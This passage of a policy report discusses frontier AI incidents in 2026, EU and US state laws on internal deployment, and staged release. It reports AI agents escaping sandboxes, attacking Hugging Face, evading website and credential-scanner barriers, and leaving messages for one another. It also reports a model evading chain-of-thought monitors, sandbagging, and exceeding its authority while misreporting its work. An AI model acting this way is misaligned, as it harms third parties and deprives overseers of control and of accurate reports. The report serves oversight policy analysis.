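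The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" and clear reporting deadlines. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators would not be able to use compulsory disclosures to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently. None of the recommendations had changed the law by early December. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation into OpenAI.

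### How often this happens

Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. This is the only figure in the three cases that resembles a rate, and it covers a narrow group of tests. All six runs involved one contractor's environments, and the figure does not measure how models behave when employees use them for ordinary work.

OpenAI's numbers are harder to turn into a rate. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so they cannot count as 700 independent failures. Their conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents most involved also had exceptionally large amounts of computing power available.

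Agents can cause trouble even on ordinary tasks, though probably less often when the work is more ordinary and they use less computing effort. The Medicare agent was only gathering statistics. In May, an OpenAI agent that could not open the files for a spreadsheet task tried, unsuccessfully, to get around its internet restrictions.

The number of known cases also depends on who looks for them. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Other cases have since come to light. OpenAI has reported that models reached the public internet during outside evaluators' tests because of a misconfigured environment. Researchers at Nightingale found that agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site.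 The researchers took this as evidence that the company had found out and shut the agents down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode.

These additional cases make it hard to treat the July incidents as one-off events, but they do not show how often such incidents happen across the industry. The cases come from only two companies, and some came to light only because one company searched its records or because outsiders noticed, so the real total is likely higher.

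### Would better research practice be enough?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and the evidence mostly supports this. Someone could have checked the internet connection before the tests, watched the logs during them, or told Claude in the prompt which systems were off limits. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, similar monitoring inside the laboratory, which OpenAI has since begun, should prevent some repeats.

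This explanation fits OpenAI's cases less well. Its agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, so a correctly configured sandbox would not necessarily have held them. The company also found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A stronger sandbox might contain a model like that, but the model would still have the same tendencies when people used it. In the Medicare case the model was supposed to be using the internet, so containment could not have been the main protection. The model needed to stop when the website refused its requests, or someone at OpenAI needed to stop it.

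Better practice would also require better decisions about when to stop a run. On June 27 OpenAI had an alert and knew which run had caused it, but the run continued. Stopping would have delayed OpenAI's research, while much of the risk of continuing fell on companies that knew nothing about the test. Clearer internal rules might have changed the decision, but OpenAI would still have been the one making it, and it had the most to lose from a delay.

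The argument for public rules is strongest on notification. A legal deadline and a designated government contact would have prevented OpenAI's email from going to a public mailbox in September. They might not have brought the news in June, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, since companies that monitor less will otherwise have less to report.

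Independent investigation is the next best candidate. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that researchers should be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Its own investigation at OpenAI did not cover the planned remedies. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that in making some judgement calls during drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

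Punishing companies could make matters worse if they responded by searching less for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary review, and the Australian committee's proposed limits on how disclosures can be used are meant to keep such reviews worthwhile for companies. The case for requiring official permission before each test is also weaker here. An official reading Anthropic's plans would have seen the same mistaken assurance that Claude had no internet access. Delaying cybersecurity tests would also delay the information developers need to design safeguards.

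The cases support duties to monitor, notify and admit investigators while a model is still in research. But a law that applied only to agents officially connected to live systems would have missed both the Hugging Face and Anthropic tests, because the companies running them believed their agents were offline.

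## Where laws draw the line between research and deployment

A law on frontier AI has to specify which event starts a developer's duties. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all impose their fullest duties when a developer supplies a model to someone else. They differ more in how they treat a model before then. The three states mention internal use in their statutes and ask for reports on it, but it is debatable whether the EU's law covers a model that only the developer's staff can use.

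### The European Union's definitions

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems separately from general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind that frontier developers train. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place a system or a model on the market, and to those that put a system into service. Much of the dispute about internal use arises because the clause does not mention putting a model into service.

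The EU AI Act defines both "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and Pistillo (2025) examines the definitions in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Placing on the market is the "first making available" of a system or model on the EU market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union". The Act calls an organisation that uses a system under its own authority a "deployer", so a developer can be the deployer of a system it has never released.

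Two exclusions in the EU AI Act protect research. Article 2(6) excludes finished systems and models that serve as scientific instruments, provided that their makers built and supplied them only for research. Article 2(8) excludes the research, testing and development that goes into making a system or model, before it goes on the market or into service.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act addresses internal use. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. This one states that a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. But the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to anything it provides to others, and the use does not affect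 people's rights. The recital adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Frontier models belong to that class, so this sentence may cancel the exemption for them, or it may mean only that they get no special relief once they are on the market.

### Two readings of internal use in Europe

On a narrow reading, the Act does not apply to a frontier model until it reaches the market. Article 2 mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach it. A developer could then use its best model internally for years without having to meet any of the Act's obligations for models.

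Pistillo, who works at the evaluation group Apollo Research and also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argues for a broader reading in his December 2025 memorandum. He reasons that employees usually use a model with tools, permissions and an interface rather than bare weights, and that this combination is an AI system. In his view, a company that gives staff in an EU office access to such a system puts it into service for its own use, and recital 97 then treats the model inside it as being on the market.

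Pistillo identifies other ways the Act could apply. It covers deployers located in the EU, which could include a foreign developer's European staff, and systems run elsewhere if someone uses their output in the EU. An American company whose agent does AI research in California could therefore come under the Act when its European employees use the results. Pistillo also considers whether using a model inside one's own business could count as placing it on the market, but he concedes that this would erase most of the difference between the Act's two terms.

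His best argument is that, under the narrow reading, the Act would still cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt those built on the most capable ones. A legislature worried about systemic risk is unlikely to have wanted that result.

The main difficulty is recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes. Pistillo quotes it in a footnote, but it plays no part in his conclusion. He also notes that the European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Under the recital, that example presumably applies only if the process is essential to a product or affects people's rights. A coding agent would often meet that condition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Amodei's 2025 statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. A company that writes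 its products this way would struggle to argue that the agent is not essential to them. A model that staff used only for long-range research would be harder to classify.

Developers might also rely on the exclusion for scientific research, since a model that designs its successor is doing research of a kind. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which comes under the Act once a company puts the resulting system into service, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which gives lighter treatment to experiments under controlled conditions that use less than one tonne of a substance a year. He would likewise judge AI research by its scale and purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate fault to study it would be scientific research, but improving the training process for the next commercial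 model would not.

Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. General findings about how models work may also end up in products.

These problems may not matter much for frontier models, because Article 2(6) exempts only systems developed "specifically" for scientific research as their "sole" purpose. A general-purpose model has more than one purpose almost by definition. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture did pure mathematics, but staff also used it for other things, so it would probably not qualify however broadly a court defined science. Pistillo leaves open the possibility that a company could qualify by building a system solely for science on top of a general model.

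The broader reading fits the text better than the narrow one when a developer's European staff use a model to build its products. The broader reading is weakest when the staff and everyone who uses the output are all outside the EU. Kwon and Casper reach a similar view, but they rely on Pistillo's memorandum for much of it, so the two papers should not count as independent support.

### What the Code of Practice adds

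The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to METR's comparison of the four laws, updated in July 2026. Meta declined to sign and must show in another way that it complies.

Signatories to the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. If a developer intends to sell a model, these commitments apply while the model is still in the laboratory. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

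None of this extends the Act to models it does not already cover. The Code binds a signatory before a release, but if the company never plans to release the model, the argument over Article 2 applies again. A signatory also sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report before placing a model on the market. The report must include how the company has already used the model to develop or oversee other models, so officials could learn about this work months after it ended. Kwon and Casper note that for a model that stays inside the company, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents.

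### How three American states define "deploy"

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access does not count if its "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Using its own model therefore makes a company a deployer under EU law but does not count as deployment under SB 53.

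The amending bill for New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in January, repeats California's definition word for word. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of that bill also exempts access for "researching" the model. The exemption would cover a university that studies how the model behaves, but not one that uses the model to study proteins.

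| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual size of model covered, in training operations | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
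| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

All three states require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

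Other duties begin earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer under California's law when it starts training a large enough model. A developer above the $500 million threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

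New York imposes nearly the same duties, but its regulator must agree to any other schedule. The state also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The act exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois' main innovation is to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no US law had done before. Morrison Foerster calls these safety audits, but METR, which read the text more closely, says auditors will check whether a developer followed its framework and published what it had to, not whether its models are safe.

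Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the big developers operate nationwide. A federal law could still override that standard, a possibility noted in California's statute.

### Would the 2026 incidents have been reportable?

California's law was already in force when models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computers, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" fits those events badly. Three of the four kinds of incident require that death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk has already happened. Changes to the bill narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually caused harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

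The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Anthropic's models do not seem to qualify, because they had internet access by mistake and did not defeat any control to get it. The agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal does not seem to qualify either, because it got around the website's barriers, not OpenAI's.

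The Hugging Face agents come closer because they broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes, but breaking out does not necessarily involve deception. The long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff is even harder to classify, because it told the user that it was getting around the credential scanner. The statute does not specify whether fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company.

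New York and Illinois allow less time for a report, but their deadlines apply only if the event meets the definition of a reportable incident. New York's 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. If a reportable incident had begun with an alert like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed on June 27, the company might have had three days from the alert to report it.

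### One model, five kinds of access

Suppose a large developer has staff in the EU and in all three states. It finishes a new frontier model after January 1, 2028, when every part of these laws will be in force, and expands access to the model in five steps.

| Who has the model | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | **Unclear.** Model duties may begin if staff in the EU use it. A Code signatory planning a release must already be managing the risks | Framework covers internal use; regular risk summaries; incident reports | As California, plus a disclosure statement, due before development | As California, plus a disclosure statement, due before the model operates in the state |
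| An outside evaluator | Probably nothing new, since the Act excludes testing before release | Nothing new if evaluation is the primary purpose | As California | As California; research on the model is also exempt |
| Ten partners | Report to the AI Office before supply to the EU market. **Unclear** if all ten are elsewhere | Public transparency report | As California | As California; the yearly audit checks it |
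| All customers | Nothing new if EU partners already had it; a signatory may need to update its report | **Unclear.** New report if the model is still "new" or has changed substantially | As California | As California |
| Anyone, through open weights | No separate trigger in the definitions; a signatory may need to update its report | **Unclear,** for the same reason | As California | As California |

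The largest legal change comes when a developer shares a model with even ten outside partners, which may be months before the public hears of it. On the plain wording of California's law, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave the model to the defenders in Project Glasswing, who used it to find security flaws in their own software. Before that, only Anthropic's staff had the model for at least six weeks, and the law required no public report during that time.

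A developer might try to describe its first partners as evaluators. The phrase "primary purpose" would limit this, because a bank that searches its own code for flaws is not mainly testing the model, even if it sends comments back. A programme in which partners both test the model and use it for their own work would be harder to classify.

The later steps have little legal effect. Under these definitions, neither growth from ten users to ten million nor the publication of a model's weights counts as a separate event. California's definition clearly covers open weights, since it mentions copying and modification, but a company that had already deployed the same model could argue that it owed no new report for publishing the weights, even though they cannot be recalled.

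The company's own framework may fill this gap. A developer can choose whether to promise an extra review before publishing weights, but if it does, it must keep the promise, because all three states treat a failure to follow the framework as a violation. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

### Testing the three gaps

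In January 2026, before Illinois had acted, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill, and identified three gaps through which internal systems might escape oversight.

The first is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, as Kwon and Casper object, but they overstate the problem by describing extensive use as the threshold that triggers obligations. In AGORA's text the word appears once, in the item about reviewing assessments before deciding on extensive use. The rules on managing internal risks, sending summaries and reporting incidents apply whether use is extensive or not.

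A more serious weakness is that California requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk without specifying what an adequate assessment contains. A developer with a minimal framework can make cursory assessments and still comply. New York requires more detail and lets its regulator write further rules, so the regulator could fix both problems without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions each year, but this duty does not cover the term "extensively".

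The second gap is that the laws require checks at fixed times, while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, although no single change looked important enough to disclose. Most of this is consistent with the statutes, which let developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification. Quarterly summaries can also miss an entire period of internal use as short as Mythos Preview's six weeks.

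The text of the Code of Practice is stronger, since it calls for an updated report when a model gains tools or computing power that materially change its abilities. But here too, the developer judges whether a change is material.

The third gap is that regulators lack information. When a product is on sale, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model produces no such signals, so officials know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot check them independently. New York's disclosure statements identify the developers but not their models.

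Two provisions soften this criticism. Large developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Such an employee may be the only person able to tell the authorities that a summary is wrong. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

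Illinois' audit narrows the gap further. If a developer's framework covers internal use, as the California model requires, an auditor can check from 2028 whether the developer kept its commitments on that use. The auditor must be competent in frontier safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must provide whatever the audit reasonably needs. However, audits will take place only once a year, and auditors cannot fault a company for faithfully following weak procedures.

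### How California is carrying out its law

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues published on November 10, 2026, describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, but waiting may leave people unprotected. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and expects public bodies to check their claims.

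Ten months after the law took effect, the Carnegie team thought California still had to settle basic questions: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The team also wants the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

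The "verify" half is less developed. The Office of Emergency Services can read incident reports and summaries, and the Attorney General can sue, but the statute gives neither of them an audit like the one in Illinois' law or a right to inspect a model. Officials can compare a company's summary with its published framework and with anything employees report, but they can't tell from the summary alone whether the underlying tests were any good.

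The public will see less than officials do, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn whether they contain useful analysis or only general reassurances.

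Singer and colleagues are well informed, but some now have ties to the parties involved. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. Their report is better evidence of which decisions California faces than of how well the state is handling them.

### Whether to extend the rules further into the laboratory

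The argument for covering more internal use is that it comes before release and affects which products exist next year and how soon they arrive, but customers can't see it. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power and medicine, where regulators get information early. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing on people.

They set out several ways to write a broader rule. One would apply when a system does important work that the company relies on, can reach sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the activity. OpenAI's internal agents that can use the company's code and Slack messages would probably qualify. This test targets the right systems, but officials would depend on the company to report that a system met it. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model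 would be easier to verify, although it could catch harmless work and miss a dangerous model that needs little computing power. Regulators could also require continuous records of changes to a model, or bar a company from releasing products until its internal use complied.

There are also good reasons to leave research alone. A single session with a model may be both an experiment and useful work. A rule that treated every such session as deployment would burden researchers and discourage some valuable experiments, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. Companies' need for secrecy is another reason for caution. The evaluator exceptions in the state laws serve safety directly, because a developer that had to publish a report each time it lent a model to a tester might do so less often.

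Extending the rules to internal use would require different safeguards from those on products, because product filters would get in the way of testing. Companies would have to pay for safeguards such as containment, monitoring and limits on access. Kwon and Casper therefore understate the burden when they suggest that an extension need not add much because developers already apply the necessary practices to their products.

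The chemicals law that Pistillo uses offers a better principle than a general exemption for research. It regulates experiments more lightly because someone is controlling the exposure. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly believed that their cybersecurity tests were contained. Legislators could reserve the lighter rules for research that a developer has shown to be contained, and apply fuller duties once a model has access to the internet or to systems the company depends on. Small experiments and most academic work would stay under the lighter rules, and a developer would have to check whether its model could reach the internet before claiming them.

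## Deciding on release, and releasing in stages

State laws and the EU's code specify what to report when a developer supplies a model to others, but the developer decides whether the model is safe enough to supply. Frontier developers usually test what the model can do, compare the results with a threshold in their own policy, test the safeguards and judge how much risk remains. Then they choose whether to withhold the model, limit access to it or offer it to everyone.

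### How OpenAI decided on Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates each step. Capability tests measure the most a model can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes testing Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

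In tests led by human experts, Astra attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

The second step is to compare such results with a threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a number, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

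OpenAI acted before it confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By August 7, when it could not yet rule out that rating, it was already expanding its safety tests and had paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. A company that treats "we cannot rule it out" as a yes needs evidence that a capability is absent before it can relax its precautions. This rule is sensible when tests tend to miss abilities, though it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

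OpenAI then tested safeguards against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra exceeding its instructions without any malicious user. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for the second kind of harm, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test whose agents had attacked Hugging Face and added decoys that would tempt a model to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same evaluation, and again zero for Astra.

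A score of zero is reassuring only if the test resembles real use. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the decoy test related to Astra's training. It added that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider signs that Astra recognises tests.

The fourth step is to judge the remaining risk, and no test produces that judgement. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage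 undetected.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh Astra's lower rate of rule-breaking against its greater ability to hide rule-breaking. The company put more weight on the lower rate, partly because Astra had evaded the monitors only when instructed to. But if a model can hide misbehaviour, a low count of observed misbehaviour is weaker evidence that it behaves well.

OpenAI put the model on general sale but restricted its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard product will not write even a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows an attack is possible. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

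### Four decisions and what followed

Astra was one of four models in 2026 that led OpenAI or Anthropic to take special precautions before a release, with different results.

| Model and date of decision | Reason for caution | Choice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability | Release, treated as High | More capable successors, with stronger cyber safeguards by OpenAI's account |
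| Claude Mythos Preview, April | It found and exploited unknown flaws in major software | No general sale; access for selected defenders | A filtered successor went on general sale in June |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical cyber capability | General sale, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | A successor with stricter cyber limits in November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |

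A cautious rating protects people only if it is clear which safeguards the rating requires. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, and a dispute soon followed over what the rating called for. *After Mythos*, an analysis by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts an allegation that OpenAI released the model without certain safeguards that some critics said were required. ARI thinks the language in companies' frameworks can be ambiguous enough to let them put deployment ahead of their own rules.

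Within about two months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, the public could buy Fable 5 for most purposes other than cyber work, which the company still restricted in November. Withholding a model can therefore mean delaying its ordinary uses while restricting one dangerous function for much longer.

OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, releasing it broadly first and adding restrictions later. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on recent V8 and Chrome flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, and it concedes that the newer model will be less useful to customers for permitted security work. In tests by the security firm Irregular, even this stronger model left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved and could not break into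 a fully protected target, so a Critical rating does not mean that a model can break into every system.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest of the four to assess. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. The reported reasons concerned the model's behaviour rather than a new level of capability.

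GPT-6.1 Astra was the only model in the 6.1 line that OpenAI shelved. OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both 6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. Jain gave no figure for OpenAI's standard for release, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault had become smaller or OpenAI had accepted more of it.

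### Where staged release came from

Releasing a model in stages is an older practice than any of these products. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, and held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted in the blog post *Staged release*, it released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published samples from all four versions so that people could train themselves and their software to recognise machine-written text.

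The plan assumed that outsiders would not catch up during the wait, but in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of the largest model three months before OpenAI released the original. The plan also assumed that a smaller model is a safer one, and that assumption has since weakened. In the V8 and Chrome test, GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, only three percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Releasing Sol first would have delayed very little of the cyber capability.

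Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed a different kind of control, in which a developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it remotely. The developer can then limit what users do and stop them from altering the model. Companies still sell closed models this way, and it made the Mythos and Astra restrictions possible. The approach depends on users being unable to defeat the filters or copy the model. ARI points to reports of Chinese developers copying models on a massive scale by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

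In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman replaced the choice between open and closed with a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmable, downloadable and fully open. Her main observation, that more openness lets more people inspect a model but gives the developer less control over risk, still holds. However, a developer no longer needs to pick one level for a whole model. OpenAI, for example, sold Astra to the public while limiting its advanced cyber functions to testers. Keeping a model closed has also proved less secure than it looked, since models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems.

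### What a stage is for

A stage can serve several purposes, and each calls for a different design. If the developer wants to learn from real use, the first users should resemble later ones, and the stage must last long enough for problems to appear and for someone to study them. OpenAI used its own staff this way with Astra, although employees are a poor guide to what hostile outsiders will try. The company began with restricted internal use, then gave the model to more employees as a coding agent, and based its monitoring for customers on the system it had developed internally.

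A stage meant to give defenders time needs users who can repair software that many others depend on. A bank can fix flaws it finds in its own code, but it can't fix the browser its customers use. The length of the stage should then depend on how fast the people making the repairs can work.

The developer of a closed model may also want to be able to stop offering it. This option is more useful when few people have access, because less harm can happen before the company reacts and fewer customers lose a service when the model is withdrawn.

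*Staged release*, written when the models on sale were much weaker, is sceptical of releasing in stages. It argues that stages do little when each model improves only slightly on the last, and that they would be unnecessary if a company tested thoroughly, left a safety margin and caught misuse as it happened. It also predicts that stages will matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. By that reasoning, the case for stages is stronger now that OpenAI classes models as Critical and concedes that its monitors can miss things.

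### A head start in numbers

How much extra time helps defenders depends on how quickly they repair flaws and how soon attackers get the same capability. In a hypothetical case, a model has found 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 60 a week. An eight-week head start lets them repair 480, leaving 520 unrepaired when attackers get an equally capable model.

The count of remaining flaws understates the benefit of the head start, because defenders keep working after it ends. They need another eight and two-thirds weeks to repair the 520 flaws left, and an average of 260 remain open during that time. Total exposure is about 2,250 flaw-weeks (260 × 8.67), with one flaw-week meaning one unrepaired flaw within attackers' reach for one week. Without any head start, the total would be about 8,330, so an eight-week head start removes 73% of the exposure even though defenders repair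 just under half the flaws in that time.

| Time until attackers have the capability | Flaws left | Later exposure, in flaw-weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| No head start | 1,000 | 8,330 |
| 2 weeks | 880 | 6,450 |
| 8 weeks | 520 | 2,250 |
| 13 weeks | 220 | 400 |
| 17 weeks or more | 0 | 0 |

The developer controls only part of this timing, because its head start ends when it or anyone else releases the capability. In April, ARI expected several other companies to have capabilities like Mythos' within weeks or months. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, while its estimate a year earlier was closer to a year. If the gap is three months, 220 flaws remain when anyone can download the capability, but if it is a year, defenders finish more than eight months before then.

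Epoch's estimates measure general ability, and the gap in cybersecurity may be longer or shorter. They also predate Mythos, so they give only a rough range for the example.

Faster repair can replace a longer delay. If maintainers have 1,000 flaws to fix, an eight-week head start at 120 repairs a week leaves 40 unfixed, the same as a 16-week head start at 60 a week. At 30 repairs a week, however, an eight-week head start leaves 760. A developer can't control when its rivals will catch up, so it may do more good by giving maintainers money, staff and tested patches than by delaying its own release further.

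Repair is more complicated in practice than in the example. A patch doesn't protect people until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Models also find more flaws as they improve. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission.

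### Schedules, rivals and open weights

A staged release may be only a launch schedule if the company sets the dates in advance and never says what finding would make it stop. Astra's general rollout looked much like this. On launch day, OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations had the model and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the first phase as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities. At the repair rate in the example, fewer than 60 flaws would be fixed in a few days.

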